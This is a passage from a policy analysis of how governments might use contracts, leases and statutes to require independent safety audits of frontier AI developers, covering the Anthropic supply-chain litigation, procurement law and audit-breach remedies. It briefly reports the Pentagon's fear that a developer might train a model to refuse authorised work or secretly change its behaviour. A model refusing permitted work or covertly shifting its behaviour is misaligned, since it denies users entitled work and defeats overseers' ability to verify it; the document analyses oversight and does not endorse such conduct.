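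Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, relied on Anthropic's statement that it trains restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design the model to refuse work the department considered authorised. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions, which concerned a different statute.

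Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk for which the law permits a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters for safety because a developer that announces a restriction gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere, while a saboteur hides what the product will do.

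The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed only one win to create legal risks for every contractor that depends on Anthropic's models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*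 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two rulings leave room for an ordinary audit condition. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. An agency could presumably refuse to buy from an unaudited developer, provided the missing audit is the real reason. If officials excluded a developer for publicly criticizing the audit standard, they could expect a First Amendment claim.

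The September ruling is a bigger problem for supporters of safety conditions. If an auditor recommended that a developer train its model to refuse certain cyberattack requests, and the developer complied, a defence secretary might use the majority's reasoning to treat the new refusals as evidence of supply chain risk. The court did not consider such a case, and a department that had required the audit would have trouble justifying that decision. But one part of the government could still penalise a developer for a safeguard that another part had rewarded.

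An audit is also a reasonable way to investigate the Pentagon's central fear, that a developer might secretly change how a new model behaves. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before use, and an independent auditor with access to training records could look for changes that those tests might miss. An audit would not settle who should decide on lawful military uses, but it would give the Pentagon better evidence about tampering than its view of Anthropic's attitude in the press.

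### A wider policy in June

The president went further in June 2026, while Lin's temporary order was still in force. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), he told defence and intelligence agencies to drop, where lawful, suppliers that showed a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the administration's AI policies.

The memorandum turns a dispute with one supplier into a general purchasing policy. A developer would find it hard to know in advance what counts as a pattern of inconsistent conduct. Repeated refusals to remove a safeguard might count, and a future administration could use similar wording against developers that refuse audits. The words "where lawful" provide some protection, and Lin's ruling limits how agencies may respond to public criticism. But the government has broad rights to end contracts for its own convenience, so a supplier might struggle to prove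 that it lost one for a forbidden reason.

Castro, who works for a think tank with corporate funders, criticises such pressure but does not want companies to set the rules either. He thinks limits on military AI belong in statute and published doctrine, because a safeguard that officials can remove through contract pressure will always be negotiable. He expects some companies to leave the federal market if they must give up every condition, and others to weaken their models to stay in it. Under his proposal, purchasing would follow standards that public institutions have already set.

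### What existing statutes provide

Only Illinois has an audit duty close to the one that supporters of contract conditions want. Its SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, and a developer cannot avoid them by turning down public contracts.

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers whose models exceed a training-computation threshold, with heavier duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check the safety frameworks companies publish.

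New York's RAISE Act, which also does not require audits, applies to large frontier developers. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power to investigate companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

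Legislation can do several things that a contract cannot. A legislature can make companies answer to a regulator that isn't also a customer. It can set qualifications for every auditor in the market, as California has begun to do. Its rules also survive the end of any deal, although a later legislature can repeal them and Congress could override state laws.

A statutory penalty can be a weaker deterrent than the loss of a contract, however. A fine of $1 million is about the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a large developer would have little financial reason to obey an audit duty if that fine were the only penalty. Losing a $200 million agreement would hurt much more. The maximum European fine is large enough to matter to any developer, but it does not enforce a duty to have regular audits.

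### Why supporters of contract conditions would not wait

One objection to relying on legislation is that governments are buying powerful models now, while the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Even the Illinois duty leaves all of 2027 uncovered, when developers may release several generations of models.

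A contract signed in January 2027 could require an audit that spring. It would also give auditors some of the early paid work that Brundage and colleagues think they need. If five agencies shared the cost of two AAL-2 audits, legislators would learn roughly how long the work takes, which records matter and where developers refuse access. They could then write a more precise audit duty than they could now. An auditor who has already examined a frontier developer would also be better prepared for the first Illinois audits.

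Most prominent supporters of contract conditions, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also want legislation, so the disagreement is mostly about what governments should do in the meantime. Tillipman's warning applies here, because a temporary arrangement can become a reason for Congress to do nothing. Companies that have adjusted to a mild audit clause may also lobby for a statute that is no stricter.

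Supporters can also point to the Anthropic cases, in which Hegseth drew his power to designate the company from two statutes rather than a contract. In one case, the result depended on a broad reading of the words "otherwise manipulate". Officials can stretch vague laws, so an audit statute with a loose standard would carry some of the same dangers as a loose contract clause.

An agency can reduce the other objections by publishing its audit standard for comment, applying it to every bidder for the same kind of work, and keeping officials who are in a dispute with a developer out of the decision. These steps would make an audit condition fairer and harder to use as a punishment, but they would do little to make it last. Even if a developer signs a three-year contract that requires a yearly audit, officials who take office after an election may be willing to delete the clause.

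## How much leverage a government has as a buyer or funder

An official who hopes to get an audit clause signed, or to keep one after an election, depends on the developer wanting the deal. The usual test is the share of the company's revenue that comes from government, which indicates how easily the company could walk away. It also matters whether the deal is worth more to the company than the audit would cost. A company that could do without government business may still accept a $1 million audit to win a $100 million order.

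### Contract values and company revenue

The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements each have a $200 million ceiling, according to the department's AI office (CDAO 2025). OpenAI's agreement now runs for two years, to June 2027, which limits spending to an average of $100 million a year. The table assumes the same term for Anthropic, whose finances are easier to check because it has filed for a stock-market listing.

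| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.21% |
| Run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | About 0.15% |
| Revenue reported for the first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 0.31% ($50 million in six months) |

A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it is well above actual revenue when a company is growing this fast. The first two figures come from AlgeriaTech, a news site, and the third from an August Reuters report citing an unnamed source. The half-year figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). On any of these measures, losing the whole agreement would have little effect on Anthropic's revenue. The government's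 share of that revenue also fell to about a seventh of its earlier size in seven months because commercial sales grew.

Government agency contracts together account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026.

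An AAL-2 audit could cost as little as $1 million, which is small next to an offer of $100 million a year. The fee is probably a smaller burden than the audit itself, since the developer has to let outsiders read its incident records and may have to delay a release if they find a problem. Even so, the offer would give a company good reason to agree.

However, the Pentagon has committed far less than that. It obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award (Breaking Defense, 2025), and HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal record for the agreement, still shows a total of about $2 million at the end of March 2026. Google's agreement also began with $1,999,998, according to HigherGov. The rest depends on options that the Pentagon may never use, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted at the time. At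 $1 million a year, one annual AAL-2 audit would use up everything OpenAI earned from the deal. If officials want a developer to accept an audit in exchange for the money, they need to offer a firm minimum order, because the company's finance department will heavily discount a ceiling.

These records may leave out classified work, and they don't include separate deals such as OpenAI's agreement with US Cyber Command, which HigherGov lists at up to $3.5 million. Another reason to doubt that federal AI budgets put much pressure on developers is that defence accounts for nearly all of the spending, and the largest contract values go to companies such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. An audit condition would bind those companies first and reach the developers only through flow-down.

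### Influence beyond the contract price

The sum above leaves out several kinds of government business. Agencies buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, which the government had approved for use at its highest classification level before the Pentagon signed its own deal with OpenAI, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). They can also get Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If Anthropic records government purchases through Amazon as commercial revenue, the prospectus figure of under 1% understates what the government is worth to it.

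Some developers also belong to groups that sell the government much more than AI. SpaceX, the rocket company whose AI arm makes Grok, said in its listing documents that strong relations with US agencies are critical to its business. Google sells agencies cloud services and office software. Threatening to withhold all federal business would give the government far more leverage over either company than over a developer that sells only AI. However, a fair-minded official would hesitate to risk a rocket contract over an AI audit.

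Reputation may matter more than any of these sales. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's view of the company could affect its commercial customers and partners as well as its public contracts. Its examples included the supply chain designation and June's export restrictions, neither of which an agency imposes by buying from another company. Most of the harm Anthropic described comes from legal powers over the company, so the prospectus is better evidence of what a hostile government can do than of what an ordinary buyer can do.

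The closest test of this leverage is what happened after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's run rate still grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May. Losing most of its Pentagon work evidently did not hold the company back, but its growth is weak evidence of how the wider measures would have affected it, because a court had suspended them in March. The episode did strengthen the Pentagon's position as a buyer, because the department showed it could replace a leading supplier within a few months and now intends to avoid relying on a single one.

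A government's leverage as a buyer depends on having a supplier that will accept its terms. If one developer agrees to an audit, the government can buy from that developer, and the others can decide whether avoiding an audit is worth losing the business. If every leading developer refuses, an agency that needs a frontier model has to either go without one or drop the audit requirement. A condition that covered all federal purchases would make it less likely that every developer would refuse, because the first to agree could win the whole federal market.

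Political will also affects what a buyer can get. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that every use of its models under its new Pentagon agreement had to comply with its own usage policies. By early 2026, the Pentagon was insisting that it be allowed all lawful uses. The known contract values had hardly changed, but officials had become much more willing to lose a supplier over the terms.

### The one-dollar deals

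In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) extended a similar offer for Claude to all three branches of government. Google and xAI then offered lower prices. According to GSA's price list, *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence"), Gemini costs $0.47 per agency until February 2027 and Grok costs $0.42 until March 2027.

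At these prices, a customer's usual remedies are useless. Withholding a dollar does the vendor no harm, and an AAL-2 audit would cost a million times as much as the subscription. A vendor could reasonably refuse to pay for an audit on the grounds that it is already giving the product away.

Yet the companies sold for a dollar to get federal employees used to their products, and many employees now are. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026). Before those people started using the tools, access to the whole federal workforce was valuable to the companies, and GSA could have asked for an audit in return. It obtained a very low price. For Claude, GSA's announcement listed only one other key feature, technical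 help with implementation.

GSA could also have offered to pay for the audits. It says its AI agreements have saved about $1.6 billion, as MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reported in October. One AAL-2 audit each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI might have cost $4 million in total, or 0.25% of that sum. GSA's estimate is probably too high, since agencies might not have bought as much at full price, but the audits would have been affordable even if the true savings were a tenth as large.

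In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, Tillipman warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Her concern was mainly that staff will by then have built their projects and routines around one chatbot, even though an agency can fairly easily replace it with another. She also noted that the FAR warns about suppliers that start by selling below cost, because the buyer may be unable to negotiate once it depends on the product.

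The renewals since then partly support her view. A year ago, agencies paid almost nothing for these companies' tools. On 1 October, OpenAI replaced its nominal price with a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, at a 50% discount. Anthropic replaced its nominal price on 27 October with a 40% discount that lasts until January 2029. But GSA kept some influence, since the OpenAI agreement includes GSA's AI terms, according to GSA. GSA had never sought an audit of developers in those terms, so the renewals don't show whether OpenAI would have refused one.

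The new prices may also make the government a more important customer. Anthropic estimates that its agreement could save the government $1 billion. At a 40% discount, agencies would save that much by paying about $1.5 billion for products with a list price of $2.5 billion. If the estimate covers the whole term, which neither company nor agency appears to have confirmed, agencies would spend roughly $670 million a year. That is nearly seven times the annual share of a Pentagon ceiling and about 1% of Anthropic's run rate in July. These figures rest on the seller's own forecast, and agencies have promised no minimum spending. They can therefore leave whenever they like, but they have also given Anthropic no guaranteed income in return for which it might accept an audit.

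The Gemini and Grok offers expire in early 2027, so GSA will soon have another chance to set audit conditions. Google's reseller has said customers must then renew at a per-user price, so both sides will have to negotiate. By then, the companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have hired external auditors. GSA could make sharing the auditor's report a condition of staying on the list, and this would cost a signatory almost nothing extra.

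### Land, power and permits

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Some of those commitments are conditional, and most of the money would be spent over a decade. Still, a company in this position has less use for another $2 million than for a site where it can connect a large data centre to the grid a year early. Governments control land, permits and some of the access to power, so a commissioning deal can offer a developer something its investors cannot.

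The United States briefly tried to use this leverage for safety. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land to lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to produce models at or above the state of the art. Agencies would speed up permitting, aiming to issue all the permits needed for construction by the end of 2025.

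In return, the two departments were to put conditions in the leases, as far as their legal powers and national security allowed. Four of them bear on audits:

- **Security.** The company would follow government-selected standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which also covered model weights kept at the site.
- **Evaluation.** The owner or operator of the data centre would sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to support research and evaluations on models developed, modified, run or stored there.
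- **Investors.** The company would report who had financed the data centre and the models in it, and would limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- **Repeat assessments.** The company would work with the government on regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

The order also called for regulations, with penalties, to protect computing hardware on Defense Department sites. When choosing among applicants, the departments had to consider each applicant's safety and security plans and whether its management structure would "help ensure sound governance" of the work at the site.

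The government would have obtained all this without a subsidy. The order required companies to pay fair market value for the land, cover the cost of environmental reviews and new transmission lines, and buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's needs. They also had to accept evaluations, all in return for a good site and quick permits, which suggests that the order's drafters thought those were worth a great deal to companies. Companies might still have refused, because they could build on private land instead.

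The order's evaluation term applied to any model at the site, including one that the developer never released, so it went beyond anything in GSA's AI clause. But it set no minimum access or testing time, and a memorandum to "facilitate" evaluations is a weak promise. The order also did not cover the developer's work at other sites or require an independent auditor to check the company's release decisions.

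It also had a gap that resembles the reseller problem in software contracts. The party that owned or operated the data centre had to sign the memorandum, and the order expressly allowed the owner and operator to be different companies. Developers often rent computing capacity, so if a property company owned the building, a cloud company ran it and an AI developer trained a model inside, the developer might not have signed anything. To close this gap, the lease would have had to require the owner and operator to get the developer's consent before it moved in.

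President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, about six months after it was issued. The departments had been due to choose the winning applicants and finish the leasing terms by 30 June, so even on schedule they would have had only about three weeks to sign a lease under the order's conditions. The order therefore provides almost no evidence about whether developers would have complied, but it does show how easily a successor can remove a condition set by executive order.

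The replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) offers companies more than the order it replaced, through an initiative to support qualifying data centre projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. It also told the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to authorise data centres on suitable federal land, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Energy Department chose four sites at or near its national laboratories, according to AI Law Wiki's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The revocation ended the general instruction to require evaluations, but a department could still include one in an individual lease or loan.

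A lease may give such a department more leverage after signing, whereas an agency that buys a chatbot becomes more dependent on the supplier each month. A company that has built a multibillion-dollar data centre on federal land can't take it elsewhere. Developers know this and will want a lease that rules out new conditions later. The department should therefore write the audit duty into the first lease and require it to cover future models, since it may not get another opportunity.

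Public computing time is a weaker inducement. A developer with $800 billion of computing commitments doesn't need a few months on a government supercomputer, though a start-up might accept an audit to get them. Government data could be worth much more, because a developer can't buy military or tax records on the open market, but officials have good reasons not to trade it. Britain's agreement with Google bars the company from training its models on government data and includes a large programme to teach public servants digital skills, according to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*. These conditions protect the customer and its staff but don't involve examining how Google develops AI.

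### States and cities

Smaller governments have the same problem. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes seven years of evaluating technology for the city of San Antonio, including nearly 30 pilot projects. When her team put requirements based on those tests into the city's larger purchases, it found that it "lacked market leverage". Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe another public agency that asked the seller of a translation tool how accurate it was and learned that the figure was proprietary. A supplier that won't disclose an error rate to an agency is unlikely to let that agency's auditor interview its staff.

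Cities have responded by working together. The GovAI Coalition, which San José leads, had more than 150 state and local agencies as members by March 2024. It published a fact sheet where vendors describe their training data, performance and bias, and standard clauses that require vendors to keep the fact sheet accurate. Polsky and Doty expect this to work because technology companies don't want to sell different products in different places, and because state and local agencies make up a significant part of their business.

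Both reasons are weaker for frontier developers. OpenAI and xAI each set up a separate government business around the time of their Pentagon awards, so they are willing to treat public customers differently. A state that signs a median-sized contract, worth about $1 million in total, is at best one of about 1,900 Anthropic customers at that level.

Royall's remedy is cooperative purchasing, in which one government runs the competition and others buy on the same contract. A hundred orders of $1 million would easily cover one shared audit. But a hundred orders for the same developer's models would be hard to find, since much of what states call AI comes from specialist software firms. Kim and Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists study of state contracts, also warn that joint purchasing can lock many governments into the same terms. If the lead state omits the audit right, no city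 that joins the contract will have it.

GSA's new agreements may become the largest joint purchase. OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounts are open to state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI says its agreement makes about 23 million public employees eligible. An audit right in the federal agreement would help a city that could never have negotiated one itself, but the city would depend on the federal government to keep that right in the agreement. A state that wanted a stricter audit would probably have to give up the discount and bargain on its own.

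States have some powers that don't depend on how much they buy. When OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, it needed to avoid a challenge from California's attorney general, who oversees charities there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. A state could ask for an independent audit in the same way. The company would have far more at stake than in a $1 million software order, but the state would have to wait until a developer needed its consent.

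## Whether an audit condition can be enforced

A developer that accepts an audit clause to get a deal may still resist the audit later, and a rival may ask a court to strike the clause out. The government therefore needs legal authority for the condition and a way to respond to a breach. It also needs qualified auditors, who are scarce.

### Legal authority in the United States

The federal government can generally choose its suppliers and set its own terms, as the Supreme Court held in 1940. But this power belongs to Congress first, so a president or agency needs a statute that delegates it. For conditions that cover the whole government, presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. One section lets the president issue policies he "considers necessary to carry out" the act. Another states the act's purpose, which is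 to provide "an economical and efficient system" of procurement. Courts disagree about how much power the purpose section adds.

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). To curb inflation, President Carter set voluntary limits on price and wage rises across the economy in 1978, then required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed the limits. Labour unions sued, but the judges upheld the programme because they found a "sufficiently close nexus" between it and economy and efficiency. If prices rose more slowly, the government would pay less for what it bought. The judges accepted that an agency might occasionally have to turn away the lowest bidder, but warned that they were not giving the president "a blank check".

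*Kahn* is encouraging for supporters of audit conditions because Carter had made a voluntary standard a condition of doing business with the government. The unions argued that this made the standard mandatory, but the court disagreed because nobody has a right to a government contract and the order carried no civil or criminal penalties. Later courts applied the test leniently. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* notes that even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency may be enough.

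Courts disagreed over the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated, arguing that fewer absences would make federal work more efficient. Three appeals courts ruled against him. The Sixth Circuit did so two to one, and the majority worried that the government's argument would leave no limit on a president's authority over contractors' employees, according to Federal News Network's *Appeals court deals another blow to contractor vaccine mandate*.

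The Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) gives the fullest reasons for reading the act narrowly. The court accepted that vaccination might well improve efficiency, but held that a statement of purpose grants no power. The president can only direct agencies to use powers granted elsewhere in the act, and an agency may restrict who can bid "only to the extent necessary" to meet its needs, or where another law authorises it. The judges contrasted requirements for a particular project with a health rule for almost every contract. They also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly before the executive can decide matters of vast economic and political significance.

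The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in April 2023. According to Mondaq's *9th Circuit Upholds President's Authority to Order Federal Contractor Vaccine Mandate*, the court regarded the government as acting as a customer rather than a regulator when it imposed the mandate. Biden withdrew the mandate the next month, and the court vacated its opinion as moot in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). The only appeals ruling in the mandate's favour is therefore no longer a precedent.

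The courts have since split again over a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit ruled against that order in November 2024, as Freedman (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce reported with approval. Three months later, the Fifth Circuit upheld it in *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025). The Fifth Circuit held that the president must consider a policy to be necessary to carry out the act, including its purpose section, and that the policy must be objectively consistent with the act. It found that the order met both requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so a developer that objected to a government-wide audit order could probably sue in a circuit that reads the act narrowly.

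The most useful precedent for drafting an audit condition comes from federal construction. A 2022 order by Biden required contractors on projects worth $35 million or more to sign agreements with unions. A senior official could waive the requirement by explaining in writing that it would not promote economy and efficiency, would leave too few bidders, or would conflict with other law. In *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, which had rejected the vaccine mandate, found that a challenge to the whole order would probably fail because the order would comply with competition law if officials applied the exceptions faithfully.

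Individual contracts did worse in court. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears complaints from bidders, sided with contractors in January 2025 because agencies had ignored their own market research and merely cited the president's policy. In another case, in December 2025, it found that the Army Corps of Engineers had not given a specific justification, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures*. An audit rule would need similar exceptions, and contracting officers would have to explain why each contract, or at least each type of contract, needs an audit.

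Writing a careful rule also takes time. The union order took 22 months to become a regulation in the FAR. At that pace, an audit rule begun in December 2026 would be ready in October 2028, after the Illinois audit duty starts. GSA's class deviations are much faster, but they cover only GSA's own contracts.

On this evidence, an audit condition has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge under either reading of the Procurement Act if it covers only the model an agency buys and the practices that could change that model or expose it to theft. The agency can explain that it needs to know whether an update has weakened the safeguards it relies on. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a broader rule, which would exclude a company from every federal contract until the government had cleared its frontier models. That rule would be easier to challenge because it looks more like regulation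 than buying. It could stop Google from selling office software to the government because of a research model that no agency uses.

Publishing audit results may also require separate authority. In a 1979 case that the Eleventh Circuit relied on, the Supreme Court held that the Procurement Act and related statutes did not authorise rules that made contractors' confidential information public.

Lawyers could also argue that the Procurement Act itself is unconstitutional. Wiley's *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* (2024) cites a dissenting judge in the Tenth Circuit who thought so because the Act gives the president almost unlimited power to make policy. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) is more optimistic about the government's chances, but advises agencies to prepare for a major questions challenge and to draft rules so that the rest survives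 if a court strikes down one part.

An agency can negotiate an audit right into a single contract without a presidential order, but it still has to show that the term serves the agency's needs. Separate statutes govern other transaction agreements, so the Procurement Act cases apply to them only indirectly.

### The link to the contract in Europe and Britain

Under article 70 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, a buyer may set special conditions for how a supplier performs a contract, including social and environmental ones. Each condition must be linked to the contract's subject matter, which is a narrower test than whether it promotes efficiency, and the buyer must announce it in the tender documents.

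Article 67 defines that link broadly. It covers the goods or services at any stage of their life cycle, including how the supplier produces them, even if the production method leaves no trace in the finished product. A buyer can therefore ask about the electricity used to make a product or the working conditions of the people who made it. Under Recital 97, which explains the rule, a buyer may not require bidders to have a particular company-wide policy on social or environmental responsibility.

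In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian electricity contract. The buyer had given bidders points for the amount of renewable electricity they could supply beyond what the buyer would use under the contract. The court accepted that a buyer could favour renewable power, but rejected this criterion because the extra electricity would go to other customers.

For a frontier developer, the production process plausibly includes training, testing and securing the model on offer, and deciding to release it. An auditor could examine all of these. A planned successor would also count if the developer will deliver it under the same contract. An internal research model would be harder to include, unless the developer used it to test the purchased model or generate its training data. The clause sketched earlier covers company-wide practices for testing, securing and releasing models,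 so a European buyer would have to narrow it to those practices as they affect the system it is buying. For everything else, the buyer would have to rely on the European Commission's powers under the AI Act.

Britain replaced its version of the European rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Conditions for taking part in a competition must be a proportionate way to ensure a supplier has the legal and financial capacity or the technical ability to perform the contract. Award criteria, which decide who wins, must relate to the contract's subject matter, which the act defines to include any aspect of production. A British buyer could therefore award points for an audit of how the developer built and secured the model. It would have more trouble excluding a bidder for refusing to open unrelated research to an auditor, especially for a small order.

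### When a developer refuses access

Suppose an agency's contract requires an annual AAL-2 audit of the current model and any planned replacement. In March the auditor asks to examine the replacement, which is due in June. The developer refuses, saying that the model is still a research system and the clause does not cover it. The agency's options depend heavily on the kind of deal it signed.

| Response | FAR contract | Other transaction agreement | Non-binding memorandum |
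|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold payment | Possible for work that falls short of the contract; easier if the clause ties payment to access | Possible if the agreement says so, for example through a milestone payment | No payment to withhold |
| Send a cure notice | Standard procedure, usually with at least 10 days to fix the problem | Only if the parties included one | Officials can ask again |
| Terminate | For breach, or for the government's convenience | On the terms the parties negotiated | Either side can leave |
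| Exclude from future work | Poor performance rating; suspension or debarment in serious cases | No follow-on award; debarment possible for serious misconduct | No breach to record |
| False Claims Act | Applies if the company knowingly seeks payment on a material false statement | Same | Normally irrelevant, because the company claims no money |
| Resolve a dispute | Contract Disputes Act | Whatever the parties agreed | No formal process |

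Under a FAR contract, the agency would probably start by sending a cure notice and holding back part of the next payment. Both work best when the clause states exactly which models the auditor may see. If it doesn't, the developer can dispute the agency's reading and keep the auditor out in the meantime. Tillipman notes that a contractor normally has to keep working during a dispute and seek relief later, usually in money, and that a dispute can take months or years. Delay can also hurt the agency, because even if it wins, the developer may have released the model long before.

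Other transaction agreements have no such default process. Tillipman points out that the Contract Disputes Act does not cover them, so remedies exist only if the parties wrote them in. This makes drafting more important, but it also lets an agency design a better remedy than the standard one. For example, the agency could make auditor access a milestone and owe nothing for the next stage of development until the auditor confirms that access was complete. If it has committed only a small part of the agreement's ceiling, as the Pentagon did at first with OpenAI and Google, it could also decline to buy more.

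Under a memorandum, officials can rely only on persuasion and publicity. A government can stop sharing its threat information with the developer or announce that the developer has withdrawn from testing. It may also have legal powers that don't depend on the memorandum, such as the export controls that Washington placed on Anthropic's models in June.

Termination is often the least useful remedy in the table, though it looks like the strongest. It ends the agency's right to audit along with the contract, and the developer can go on building the model for other customers. The agency must also replace a product that its staff rely on. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the technology until it had a replacement. A developer that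 knows an agency depends on its product has little reason to fear termination over an audit.

Carter's officials anticipated a similar problem in 1979. According to the D.C. Circuit, their rules let them waive termination if a product was essential to national security or public safety and had no feasible alternative. The waiver was sensible, but it meant that the suppliers hardest to replace were the least likely to lose their contracts for breaking the rules. The Pentagon did later replace Claude for most of its AI work, but an agency that wants a credible threat needs either a second supplier before the dispute starts or a smaller remedy that it can realistically use, such as refusing the new model while continuing to pay for the old one.

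The agency can end a contract for its own convenience without proving a breach, but it then generally pays for work already done and some of the developer's costs. If it terminates for breach instead, the developer can be liable for the extra cost of a replacement, and other agencies have a reason to be wary of the developer. However, the developer can challenge a termination for breach.

Suspension and debarment go further by excluding a company from new federal awards. Suspension is temporary and usually imposed during an investigation, while debarment typically lasts up to three years. Both exist to protect the government, not to punish, so an honest disagreement about whether a clause covers a research model would rarely justify either, though a deliberate refusal to perform clear duties might. Even then, an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason, and is likely to do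 so when the supplier is hard to replace.

In the EU and Britain, a buyer may exclude a supplier for serious failures on an earlier public contract, but the main ground for exclusion applies only if the failure led to termination, damages or a comparable sanction. British law also lets a buyer exclude a supplier that performed badly and did not improve when given a proper opportunity. If the first agency accepts a supplier's refusal to be audited without objecting, the next agency may have no grounds to exclude that supplier.

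### False Claims Act liability

An open refusal like the one in the example is a breach of contract, but it does not deceive anyone. The False Claims Act becomes relevant if the developer hides the replacement model, tells the auditor that it has disclosed every model the clause covers, and then invoices the agency. The statute also applies to other transaction agreements, because it covers requests for federal money whatever form the deal takes.

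The government would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, or was at least reckless about it, and that the falsehood was material. Mondaq explains materiality through *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, a 2016 Supreme Court case in which the question was essentially whether the government would have refused to pay had it known the truth. The White House budget office has already called compliance with its AI neutrality requirements "material to contract eligibility and payment", apparently to help meet this test, and an audit clause could use the same words.

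Labeling the audit requirement a condition of payment would help, but the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that such a label is relevant, not decisive. The Court also said that if the government knows about a breach and pays in full anyway, this is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So if an agency depends on a model and keeps paying after it learns that the auditor did not get full access, it could weaken a later case. Officials who tolerate small breaches of an audit clause may therefore give up the most powerful remedy for a large one.

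Damages are also hard to predict. Suppose the agency paid $10 million in the year the developer hid the model. If a court decided that the service was worthless without a proper audit, triple damages would be $30 million. If the service worked well and the court counted only the value of the missing audit, at $1 million, triple damages would be $3 million. The developer would also owe a penalty for each false claim, so it could owe more if it invoiced monthly rather than yearly. In the one-dollar deals, those penalties would be almost all that the developer could owe.

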